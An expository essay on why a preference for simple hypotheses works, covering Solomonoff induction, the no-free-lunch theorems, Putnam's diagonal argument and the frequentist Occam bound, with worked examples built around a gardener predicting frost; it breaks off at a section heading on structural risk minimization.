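# Why a preference for simple hypotheses works for learning about parts of the world

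## The question and the concepts it needs

Occam's razor is the principle that when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, one should prefer the simpler. It is named after the fourteenth-century English friar William of Ockham, but its best-known wording, that entities must not be multiplied beyond necessity, comes from the Franciscan John Punch in 1639. In machine learning the principle appears as simplicity bias, a learner's tendency to choose hypotheses with short descriptions from among those that fit the data. Simplicity bias is one kind of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well.

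A preference for simple hypotheses works for learning about small parts of the world. A child learning English picks up the rule "add -ed" for the past tense and gets most new verbs right. A weather model forecasts rain over one region from regularities in pressure and humidity. An image classifier separates cats from dogs without information about where animals come from. Each ends up with a local model, a rule that predicts one part of the world and makes no prediction about the rest. Yet one of the best-known justifications for preferring simplicity, which began with Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, is usually read as claiming that the universe, or all that anyone observes of it, is the output of a short program. It is not obvious why that claim would justify preferring simple hypotheses about only one part of the world.

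The same difficulty came up on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, when the agent-foundations researcher Thane Ruthenis published *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4*. Ruthenis asks there why the universe should have a compact, readable description at all, and answers in part that histories with levels of abstraction are simpler than histories without them. A commenter asked why we should measure the complexity of the whole low-level history, and said they preferred frequentist justifications of complexity priors because these explain why such priors work "even on small parts of the universe". When Ruthenis asked for more, the commenter cited a textbook bound on the difference between a hypothesis's error on past data and its error on new data. The bound requires something like independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and the commenter wished for a weaker requirement.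 But the commenter also observed that people trust rules of thumb on roughly these grounds, because the rule has a good record and nothing suggests that the next case will differ.

### Three claims under one name

Some of the disagreement over why simplicity works is only apparent, because people use "Occam's razor" for three claims that do not imply one another:

- Simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.
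- A simple hypothesis's track record is a better guide to its future record than the equally good track record of a complicated one.
- Learners that favour simple functions do well on the tasks people give them.

The whole-universe account is a defense of the claim about truth. In Solomonoff's version, a predictor gives each hypothesis a lower starting weight the longer its shortest encoding is, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data come in. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* presents this as a theoretical ideal for predicting any sequence that a computable process generates. The philosopher Richard Swinburne took a similar position in 1997, arguing that simplicity is evidence for truth and that this is an ultimate a priori principle.

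The frequentist account needs only the claim about track records. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, bases the argument on the standard mathematical framework for machine learning. A simpler class of hypotheses has better guarantees that performance on a sample will carry over to new cases, so anyone who wants those guarantees has a reason to use a simpler class. The argument does not require the truth to be simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is sceptical of most appeals to the razor, quotes Sterkenburg's own verdict that the argument "does not rely on any extra-theoretical assumptions" of that kind. A later paper with the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), extends the argument to regularization, which means giving up some fit to the data in exchange for simplicity.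 On the PAC-Bayes account, the same claim holds for beliefs spread over many hypotheses, measured against a prior that need not be true. On either account, a forecaster can believe that the weather comes from a very complicated process and still be right to choose a simple rule when there are few records.

It is fair to ask whether this should be called Occam's razor. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that "Occam's Razor", a 1987 article by Blumer and colleagues, is not really about the razor. The 1987 article encodes each hypothesis as a string of bits and measures simplicity by the string's length. The objection has some merit, because the guarantee rests on there being few short strings and does not require those strings to stand for hypotheses that anyone would find simple. Sterkenburg treats simplicity as a property of classes of hypotheses, not of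 individual hypotheses.

The empirical account includes the claim that actual learners favour simple functions and that such functions solve actual tasks. Both parts are matters of fact, so evidence can count against either. Some of the evidence is older than modern neural networks. In a review of economic forecasting, across the 25 papers that gave figures for both simple and complex methods, complexity raised forecast errors by 27 percent on average. This is suggestive at most, because the review compared forecasting methods, not description lengths in bits. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) warns against circular reasoning. One may take the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple, but one cannot then use that simplicity to explain the success.

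### Hypotheses, codes and complexity

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* also criticizes the word "simplicity" as vague. Learning theorists make it precise by choosing a specific code, and the choice matters a good deal.

A hypothesis is a function that assigns a label to every possible input. A gardener who wants warning of frost might use the hypothesis "frost tonight if the temperature at dusk is below 4 °C", which labels every evening, including future ones. A prior assigns weights to hypotheses before the data arrive. The gardener might give 0.7 to the dusk rule and 0.3 to a rule about clear skies.

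Description length is the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis in a code chosen in advance. Suppose the gardener's code uses 3 bits to name one of eight instruments, 5 bits to name one of 32 thresholds, and 1 bit to indicate whether another condition follows. The dusk rule is then 9 bits long, and a rule with two conditions is 18.

That last bit makes the code prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where a codeword ends. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix-free code, but 0 and 01 do not, because after a 0 the reader cannot tell whether to stop. If each codeword of length $L$ in a prefix-free code gets the weight $2^{-L}$, the weights add up to at most 1, so every such code also defines a prior. In the gardener's code, the dusk rule gets 1/512, any rule with two conditions gets 1/262,144, and the 256 rules with a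 single condition together get half of the total weight.

One can also turn any prior $\nu$ into a prefix-free code that uses about $\log_2 (1/\nu(h))$ bits for hypothesis $h$, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. This is a problem because any preference can then pass as a preference for short descriptions. For example, a gardener who unreasonably favours a rule about the neighbour's cat can give that rule a one-bit codeword. The choice of language is therefore part of the inductive bias, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* states.

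Kolmogorov complexity narrows the choice by using programs as the code. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal computer, a machine that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. A million alternating zeros and ones have a short program, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the tosses themselves. The universal prior is Solomonoff's probability assignment, in which each program of length $L$ bits contributes weight $2^{-L}$. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists two well-known problems with this prior: it depends on the choice of universal computer, and no algorithm can compute it. A standard reply to the first problem is that the different priors converge as data accumulate, but this helps little when a learner has only sixty evenings of data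 about one garden.

### Errors, samples and shifts

The training error of a hypothesis is the share of the sample that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong, where the example comes from the same distribution as the sample. For a hypothesis $h$, a sample $S$ and a distribution $D$ over inputs $x$ with labels $y$:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in S : h(x) \neq y\}|}{|S|}, \qquad L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y].$$

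If the dusk rule fails on 3 of 60 recorded evenings, its training error is 5 percent. If it would fail on 8 percent of all evenings the local climate produces, its true error is 8 percent. The generalization gap is the difference between these errors, here 3 percentage points. The gardener can calculate the training error but cares about the true error, and most of learning theory concerns the gap between them. A rule with a small gap can still be bad, since a rule that fails on half of the recorded evenings and half of the later ones has no gap.

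Nearly all of that theory assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. If the gardener wants to predict evenings within a forty-year record, sixty evenings picked at random from that record satisfy the assumption, but sixty consecutive evenings do not, because a cold evening tends to follow another cold one. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a learner was trained on and the one it is used on, as when the gardener moves from a valley to a hilltop and keeps using the dusk rule.

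### No free lunch

Even with perfect i.i.d. data, fitting the sample does not determine what to predict for inputs outside it. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, make this precise, and a very small world is enough to illustrate them.

Let an input be three binary digits, so that there are eight inputs, from 000 to 111. A labelling gives each input a 0 or a 1, and there are $2^8 = 256$ labellings. Suppose a learner receives the labels of five inputs: 0 for each of 000, 001, 010 and 011, and 1 for 100. The rule "copy the first digit" fits all five. So does the rule "answer 1 for 100 and 0 for everything else". On the three remaining inputs the two rules disagree completely, and eight labellings are still possible:

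| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | Correct answers from "copy the first digit" | Correct answers from "1 only for 100" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other set of predictions also averages 1.5 correct out of 3, because each unseen input has label 0 in four of the eight rows and label 1 in the other four. The five known inputs could have been labelled in 32 ways, each leaving eight labellings open, and the same count applies to each. So no learner does better than random guessing on unseen inputs when averaged over all 256 labellings. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general version by the same counting. With $n$ inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ inputs seen, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data, and exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of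 them give a given unseen input any particular label.

A preference for simple rules helps on some labellings and hurts on others. Suppose a learner can choose among only eight rules: always 0, always 1, copy one of the three digits, or reverse one of the three. The five examples distinguish these rules, so if one of them is true, the learner gets every unseen input right. But if the true labelling matches one of the eight rules on the five examples and has the opposite labels on 101, 110 and 111, the learner sees the same examples, makes the same predictions, and gets every unseen input wrong.

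Ebtekar and colleagues argue that people cannot justify preferring some rules by appealing to experience, because learning which problems to expect is itself a learning problem, to which the same count applies. In their toy model of evolution, each creature computes a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18 and survives a day only if it returns that day's number unchanged. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has those three right, but if the original population was a uniform sample of all possible functions, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the point to scientific method. It considers two scientists with the same favourite algorithms, one of whom picks whichever does best on held-out data while the other picks whichever does worst. Each way of picking is itself a learning algorithm,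 so the theorem gives no a priori reason to prefer the first scientist.

All of this depends on counting the 256 labellings equally, which is a strong assumption. A uniform prior over labellings amounts to a belief that seen labels carry no information about unseen ones, which already rules out learning. So the theorem shows that data alone are not enough for learning to succeed, but it is no evidence that learning fails in the actual world. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) makes a related reply, that many standard algorithms were never meant to work from data alone. They also take as input a model, meaning a restricted class of hypotheses, and we can fairly expect them to do well only relative to that model.

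Somebody still has to choose the model, and making it small is not enough. Ebtekar and colleagues take three observations on the numbers 0 to 18, in which 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. With arithmetic modulo 19, the functions $x$ and $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ both fit these observations, but the first sends 0 to 0 and the second sends 0 to 9. The first belongs to the class of all straight lines $a_1 x + a_0$, and the second to the class of all functions $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1 x + a_0$. Each class has 361 members, so both are equally safe against overfitting, which is doing much worse on new data than on the sample. They differ in which truths they underfit, that is, fail to match even on the sample. The size of the classes doesn't explain why almost everyone would pick the straight lines.

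Every account of why simplicity works therefore needs a source for its restriction. In the whole-universe account, the source is the short program assumed to generate the data. In the frequentist and PAC-Bayes accounts, the user supplies the restriction by fixing a code or a prior before seeing the data. The guarantee holds whatever the user picks, but a poor choice results in a poor fit. Researchers who take the empirical approach look for the restriction in how the learner is built and in the kinds of task people give it. For a neural network, the relevant part of its construction is the parameter-function map, which takes each parameter setting to the input-output function the network computes with it.

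## The whole-universe account

Solomonoff's predictor guesses the next item in a sequence from all the items before it. Using the method requires no belief about the universe. Such a belief serves to explain why short programs should predict well.

### How the predictor works

The data have to be a string of bits. A gardener could write 1 for each evening with frost and 0 for each evening without. The predictor then works in four steps:

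1. Take every program for a chosen universal computer, and give each program of length $L$ bits the weight $2^{-L}$.
2. Run the programs, and discard those whose output contradicts the data.
3. Add up the weight of the remaining programs that print a 1 next, and divide it by the total remaining weight. The result is the probability that the next bit is a 1.
4. When the next bit arrives, go back to step 2.

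Suppose that only four programs existed:

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 00000000… |
| Repeat 01 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 01010101… |
| Repeat 0001 | 6 bits | 1/64 | 00010001… |
| Print 0 three times, then 1 forever | 7 bits | 1/128 | 00011111… |

The data 000 rule out the program that repeats 01. The other three have weights of 16/128, 2/128 and 1/128, so the probability of another 0 is 16/19, or 84 percent. If a 1 comes instead, it rules out the shortest program too, and "repeat 0001" is twice as likely as the longest program. If the bit after that is also a 1, only the longest program is left.

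With all programs included, the probability of a string $x$ on a universal computer $U$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}, \qquad M(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}.$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$, $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$, and $x1$ is $x$ followed by a 1. $M(x)$ is also the probability that the computer prints something starting with $x$ when fair coin tosses determine each bit of its program. In *Law without law*, the physicist Müller (2019) compares this to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are easier to reach. Even the first million binary digits of π, which look random, are easier to draw than a particular run of a thousand coin tosses.

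Many sources, such as the weather, are hard to predict with certainty, so it helps to let each hypothesis be an assignment of probabilities to sequences. If $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$ is a list of such hypotheses, the predictor is a weighted average of them, called a Bayesian mixture:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x), \qquad w(i) > 0, \qquad \sum_i w(i) \le 1.$$

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents a theorem that the coin-tossing formula and the mixture formula define the same family of priors. For this to hold, the list has to include hypotheses whose programs may stop printing. Because of those programs, the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than 1, so one has to rescale them to get proper probabilities.

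### The regret bound

Log loss is a standard way to score forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability $q$ to the bit that occurred loses $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is 0 for a correct certainty, 1 for a probability of 1/2 and 2 for a probability of 1/4. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the total loss of hypothesis $i$ on $x$ is $-\log_2 \mu_i(x)$. Regret is the extra loss of one predictor compared with another. The proof that the mixture has limited regret against every hypothesis on its list takes two lines:

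$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w(j)\,\mu_j(x) \;\ge\; w(i)\,\mu_i(x),$$

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) - \big(-\log_2 \mu_i(x)\big) = -\log_2 \frac{\xi(x)}{\mu_i(x)} \;\le\; -\log_2 w(i).$$

Suppose a 60-bit program, which has weight $2^{-60}$, gives the right probabilities for some source. The mixture then loses at most 60 bits more than that program in total, however long the sequence is. Over a million bits, this averages at most 0.00006 extra bits per prediction. If the program predicts every bit with certainty, its loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 60 bits in total. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 60 times.

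The bound is much less useful for short sequences. A forecaster who answers "50 percent" every time loses one bit per observation, or 60 bits on sixty evenings of frost records. So if the pattern takes 60 bits to describe, the bound doesn't guarantee that a gardener with sixty evenings of records will do better than this forecaster. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a defence of Solomonoff's approach, concedes that other methods may do better on short sequences and recommends adding prior knowledge. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) suggests, as one way to do this, giving the computer that knowledge as an extra input. If the gardener's background knowledge shortens the program from 60 bits to 9, the bound falls to 9 bits.

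If the data come from one of the hypotheses on the list, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions also converge to the true probabilities. Sterkenburg derives this result from a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins. The regret bound holds on every sequence, including one whose pattern changes midway, even if no hypothesis on the list is true.

### Programs for whole universes

A bound of this kind is useful only if some short program predicts the data well. On the whole-universe account, we should expect such a program to exist because the data are part of a universe that comes from a short program.

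Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe on one computer. The computer spends every second step on the first program, every second remaining step on the next program, and so on, so it eventually reaches every moment of every universe. The program for doing this is very short. A program for only one universe is usually much longer, because most histories have no short description. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Schmidhuber concludes that running all the universes is simpler than running only ours.

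He then asks whether a short program runs our universe. Its history so far is regular enough to have come from one, and it could have been much noisier. Under the universal prior, the shortest programs that fit this history contribute most of its probability. The program is therefore probably short, and the regularity will probably continue. But Schmidhuber assumes the universal prior from the start, so the argument gives no independent reason to adopt it. His later paper *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* has the same problem. In it he assumes that the history of the universe has a finite description, on the grounds that "we prefer simple, formally describable explanations over complex, nondescribable ones", but this doesn't explain why simplicity is a good guide.

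Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, derives the razor from five assumptions:

- An observer's experience is a single sequence of bits.
- There is an objective world that does not depend on any particular observer.
- The world is computable, meaning that some program outputs its entire history.
- The observer is a computable process within that world.
- The programs for the universe and for the observer are a random sample from all programs.

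The derivation is a matter of counting. Consider all programs of up to $L$ bits and treat them as equally likely. Let the shortest program that fits the observations have $l$ bits. Adding junk to the end of this program, where the computer never reads it, does not change the output. There are about $2^{L-l}$ ways to add junk, and a theorem of algorithmic information theory shows that there are not many more programs than this that fit the observations. Now take one possible future, and let $l'$ be the length of the shortest program that produces the observations followed by that future. About $2^{L-l'}$ programs do so, and the probability of that future is approximately

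$$\frac{2^{L-l'}}{2^{L-l}} = 2^{-(l'-l)}.$$

If the past pattern continues under a 100-bit program and breaks under a 110-bit one, continuation is about $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely, whatever the value of $L$. Simple universes are likely because so many long programs are short ones with junk at the end. The random sampling itself does not favour short programs, since most programs of up to $L$ bits are nearly $L$ bits long. Hutter simplifies the count by letting the observer see the whole universe, but elsewhere in the paper he adds a program that locates an observer who sees only part of it.

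### The case for the account

The account does not need i.i.d. data. A program can make each bit depend on all the earlier ones, so sixty consecutive evenings are as acceptable as sixty picked at random.

It also provides one prior for every subject. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* describes Solomonoff's hypotheses as a single class "suitable for all induction problems", so an astronomer and a linguist can start from the same weights. The prior also handles strict laws, which cause trouble for many classical priors. If a statistician spreads belief smoothly over the possible proportions of black ravens, a proportion of exactly 100 percent has probability zero, and observing more black ravens can never raise it. The universal prior gives "all ravens are black" positive weight from the start.

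The account's greatest attraction may be that it gives a reason to expect past regularities to continue. Müller proves a general version of this without assuming an external world. He assumes only that algorithmic probability, the rescaled form of $M$, gives the actual chances of what an observer will see next. Suppose a program checks after each new bit whether some property still holds, for example whether at least 90 percent of the bits so far are ones. If the property can always continue to hold, and has held at every check so far, the probability that it holds at the next check approaches 1 as the number of checks grows. It does so fast enough that the probabilities of failure add up to a finite number, even over an infinite future.

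The account also has an answer to the no-free-lunch theorems, because Hutter gives equal weight to programs rather than to labellings. Many programs print regular sequences, so these get far more weight than random-looking ones, which makes past data informative about the future.

### The choice of universal machine

Neth uses a string of ten zeros to show how the predictions depend on the choice of universal computer. In a familiar programming language, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones forever", so the next bit is probably a 0. But one can design a universal computer on which the second program is shorter, and a predictor based on that computer expects a 1. This is a version of Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman called a thing grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and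 grue, and which word counts as simpler depends on the language.

The standard reply is that the different priors converge, based on the invariance theorem. A string's Kolmogorov complexities on two universal computers differ by at most a constant, the length of a translation program, however long the string. Suppose "print 0 forever" takes 3 bits on a familiar computer, and a strange computer needs 200 bits to imitate the familiar one. The strange computer then has a 203-bit program for the endless string of zeros. By the regret bound, a predictor based on the strange computer loses at most 203 bits on that string, so it gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 or less at most 203 times.

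This limits the damage over a long sequence, but not over the gardener's sixty evenings. The constant also depends on the pair of computers. Sterkenburg notes that, for a fixed string, one can choose two computers whose complexities differ by any amount. Even for two fixed computers, the theorem bounds only the ratio between the probabilities of whole strings, so the next-bit predictions converge with probability 1 but not necessarily on every sequence. Müller accepts that a suitable choice of computer can give the next bit almost any probability. He therefore counts only results that hold for every universal computer as predictions of his theory, and these concern the long run. His theorem about regularities has the same limit, because it applies to both grue-like and ordinary properties.

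It is reasonable to prefer a computer on which familiar patterns have short programs. But that preference comes from experience of which patterns occur, and the universal prior was supposed to come before all experience.

### Whether the world is computable

Müller argues that experience supports the assumption that the world is computable. No one has identified a physical system that computes what an ordinary computer cannot, and quantum computers, though faster at some tasks, compute the same functions. Sterkenburg replies that this is still an inductive assumption and is hard to evaluate.

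Quantum physics raises a more specific difficulty. If atoms decay truly at random, the history of the universe contains a vast number of incompressible bits, and no short program can print it. Schmidhuber suggests that the apparent noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output only looks random. He predicts that a search could reveal hidden patterns in the timing of beta decay. But he admits that no upper limit is known for how long the search might take, so a failure to find patterns would not refute him.

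Hutter has a less speculative way to allow for noise. He scores a theory by the length of its program plus the number of bits needed to record the random outcomes, so only the laws have to be short. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. By the regret bound, a predictor that started with no knowledge of physics could lose 160,000 bits before it caught up with one that already had the ten-page program.

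A defender can also give up the claim about the world, because the regret bound holds whether or not a program generated the sequence. The mixture therefore does nearly as well as any computable predictor on whatever happens. The mixture is not itself a usable method, but, as Sterkenburg explains, it may seem to succeed whenever any usable method does, because people can only use computable predictors.

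### Putnam's diagonal argument

The universal prior is incomputable because calculating $M(x)$ requires knowing which programs will eventually print $x$. Some programs run for a very long time without printing anything, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a program will print something later. Running more programs for longer gives estimates of $M(x)$ that rise towards the true value, but one never knows how close they are.

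In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable method could do the same job. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. At each step, the program computes the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, then writes 1 if this probability is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. It loses at least one bit at every step, while the program that generates the sequence loses none, so the predictor's regret grows forever. For a predictor that always answers "50 percent", the sequence is 0000…, which almost any other predictor would learn. A more sophisticated computable predictor also fails on some sequence, though a more complicated one.

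Solomonoff, and later Leonid Levin with more rigour, tried to get around this problem by enlarging the class of hypotheses. The larger class includes every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and the universal prior belongs to it. But making a prediction requires dividing $M(x1)$ by $M(x)$, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate the result from below. The estimates still converge, but a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one. A forecaster has to stop at some estimate. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the forecaster has a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

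Solomonoff responded in 1997 that his prior can serve as a "gold standard" for induction. People cannot meet the standard, but they can approach it, for example by running each program only for a limited time and raising the limit as computers improve. An ideal can be useful even if no one attains it, but it should help people choose between two imperfect methods, and Sterkenburg argues that this one does not. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal computer and a time limit under which the predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. Every approximation also lacks what made the ideal attractive, success on all computable sequences. He thinks the remaining advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

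Neth combines this problem with the choice of universal machine to form a dilemma. Defenders answer the worry about the choice of machine by saying that the different priors converge, and the worry about computability by appealing to approximations. But the approximations need not converge. Putnam's argument shows that each computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may do this for different sequences. If they do, a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that at least one of them gives positive probability to polarization, in which the same evidence moves the two towards complete disagreement. One could accept only approximations that give probability zero to the same sequences, but this would be a substantive assumption about the world of the kind that the universal prior was meant to avoid.

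A defender might say that their real prior is still Solomonoff's and that they use the approximations only to calculate. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if someone could hold an incomputable prior, but he doubts that any physical agent can. His argument leaves open whether the approximations people would actually build disagree, but it shows that computable predictors lack the guarantee of agreement that the convergence theorem was supposed to provide.

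### Whether simplicity does the work

Sterkenburg also questions whether the theorems about Solomonoff's predictor support Occam's razor at all, a point he first made in 2016. Their proofs depend on dominance, which means that for each hypothesis on the list, the mixture gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Any positive weights ensure this. If a particular million-bit program gets a weight of 1/2 and the other half is spread over all the remaining programs, the convergence theorem still holds, and the predictor's loss exceeds that program's by at most one bit.

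When there are infinitely many programs, some preference for short ones is unavoidable. At most a thousand programs can have a weight of 1/1000 or more, so beyond some length every program has less than that. But this allows someone to prefer longer programs to shorter ones among the first trillion, so it is much weaker than the razor scientists use.

The weights do affect how quickly the predictor learns. Since the extra loss is at most $-\log_2 w(i)$, a preference for short programs gives a strong guarantee if a short program predicts the data well, and a weak one otherwise. Dominance gives no reason to expect that such a program exists, so the account has to rely on Hutter's sampling assumption. But counting programs equally, rather than labellings, is itself an inductive bias. Hutter defends this choice by saying that the world has some computable structure, which he considers at least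 as safe an assumption as that classical logic is good for reasoning about the world. This assumption is too weak, because a computable world can still have no program short enough to help anyone who lives in it.

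## The frequentist account

The frequentist account starts with a rule that has done well on a random sample and gives a limit on how much worse the rule can do on further cases from the same source. The limit is tighter for rules with shorter descriptions. The account is not meant to explain why a short program should predict the world well.

### The Occam bound

Blumer and colleagues proved the original result, for data without noise, in *Occam's razor* (1987). The version below allows noise. It comes from chapter 7 of the 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, whose presentation Sterkenburg follows.

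Suppose the gardener settles on the dusk rule before looking at any records, then tests it on $m$ evenings picked at random. Each test is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the rule's true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the share of wrong answers can stray from that probability:

$$\Pr\big[\,|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| > \varepsilon\,\big] \;\le\; 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

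With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is 5 percent when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.014. So there is at least a 95 percent probability that the training error and the true error differ by no more than 1.4 percentage points.

But learners usually look through many rules and keep the one that fits best, which makes a good record weaker evidence. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them gets all ten right by luck. The guarantee therefore has to cover every rule at once, which the union bound makes possible. This bound is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. So a learner who accepts a total failure probability of $\delta$ can divide it among the rules, as long as the shares add up to no more than $\delta$.

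Description length determines the shares. In a prefix-free code, the weights $2^{-|h|}$ add up to at most 1, where $|h|$ is the length in bits of the codeword for $h$. Rule $h$ can therefore have the share $\delta\,2^{-|h|}$. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to this share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the Occam bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ in the code satisfies

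$$|L_D(h) - L_S(h)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the bound gives these limits:

| Description length | Largest generalization gap |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.06 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 |

A 100-bit rule that fails on 2 percent of the sample should therefore fail on at most about 8 percent of further cases. For a 10,000-bit rule with the same record, the limit is 61 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. This makes sense because 10,000 bits are enough to write down the label of every example in the sample, and a rule that only records those labels may not work on new examples.

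The guarantee for the gardener's dusk rule is weaker. The rule is 9 bits long, and with sixty randomly chosen evenings its true error could exceed its training error by as much as 29 percentage points. Its training error of 5 percent therefore guarantees only that its true error is at most 34 percent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 2,000 evenings.

The guarantee is stronger when a rule makes no mistakes on the sample, the case Blumer and colleagues studied. A rule with a true error above $\varepsilon$ gets all $m$ random examples right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With the same division of $\delta$, a 100-bit rule with a perfect record on 10,000 examples has a true error of at most 0.7 percent, while a 10,000-bit rule with the same record has a true error of at most 50 percent.

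For some kinds of rule, finding the shortest one that fits a sample is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on large samples. Blumer and colleagues showed that a learner does not need the shortest rule. They defined an Occam algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sample's size. If a rule $f$ of length $\ell(f)$ produced the labels, the algorithm must also return a rule that fits all $m$ examples and has at most $\ell(f)^c m^\alpha$ bits, where $c \ge 1$ and $0 \le \alpha < 1$ (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*).

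Because $\alpha$ is below 1, the maximum length of the rule grows more slowly than the sample. Suppose $f$ has 100 bits, $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$. With 10,000 examples, the algorithm may return a 10,000-bit rule, and the guarantee is worthless. With a million examples, it may return a 100,000-bit rule, and the true error is at most about 7 percent. With 100 million, the bound on the error falls below 1 percent.

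### Why the bound suits parts of the world

The gardener can use the Occam bound without assuming anything about the rest of the world. The distribution $D$ covers only the evenings that the gardener samples from, so the derivation doesn't involve the weather over the ocean or the origin of the laws of physics. The bound also holds if none of the rules is always right. Frost may depend on many things that a thermometer doesn't measure, so that two evenings with identical readings end differently. The dusk rule then has a higher true error, but the bound on the gap between that error and its error on the sample is the same.

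The derivation also makes no assumption about how likely simple rules are to be right. The weights $2^{-|h|}$ look like those in the universal prior, but they are shares of a permitted failure probability, not degrees of belief. A gardener who gives the dusk rule a share of $\delta/512$ is not claiming that it has one chance in 512 of being true. In his talk *Lucky Ockham*, Grünwald discusses several guarantees that depend on such weights and points out that none of them assumes that "the truth is likely to have a short description". In his terms, the learner is lucky if a rule with a high weight turns out to predict well, and then gets a strong guarantee. Otherwise the guarantee still holds but is weak. A learner can give a rule a low weight because they expect it to predict badly, or because it would be of little use.

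Solomonoff's regret bound has the same logarithmic penalty for low weights as the Occam bound. It holds on every sequence, but it only compares the mixture with other predictors, all of which may do badly. Although the Occam bound requires i.i.d. data, it gives an upper bound on the true error itself. The commenter on Ruthenis's post was asking for this kind of justification, since it applies to one garden as well as to a universe.

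The bound does not guarantee that a simple rule with a low training error exists. If coin tosses decided whether each evening had frost, every rule would have a true error of 50 percent. The bound would still hold, but the gardener would learn from it only that no short rule was any good. A participant in a LessWrong discussion started by the user cousin_it pointed out that learning theory never guarantees that you will find a function that fits, only that a function from a small enough class will probably generalize if it does fit. So the frequentist account explains why we can trust a simple rule with a good record, but not why there are so many such rules.

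The 95 percent applies to the whole procedure before sampling, so it does not follow that the rule one ends up with has a 95 percent chance of a small gap. In the later of his two papers called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg mentions two ways to get from the procedure to the particular case. The first, following the statistician Ronald Fisher, is to argue that either the gap is small or something rare has happened, and that it is reasonable to dismiss the rare event. The second, following Jerzy Neyman, is to argue that a person who always acts on such bounds will seldom go wrong in the long run. Sterkenburg defends neither argument in detail and simply accepts that guarantees of this kind can justify a method.

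### Structural risk minimization

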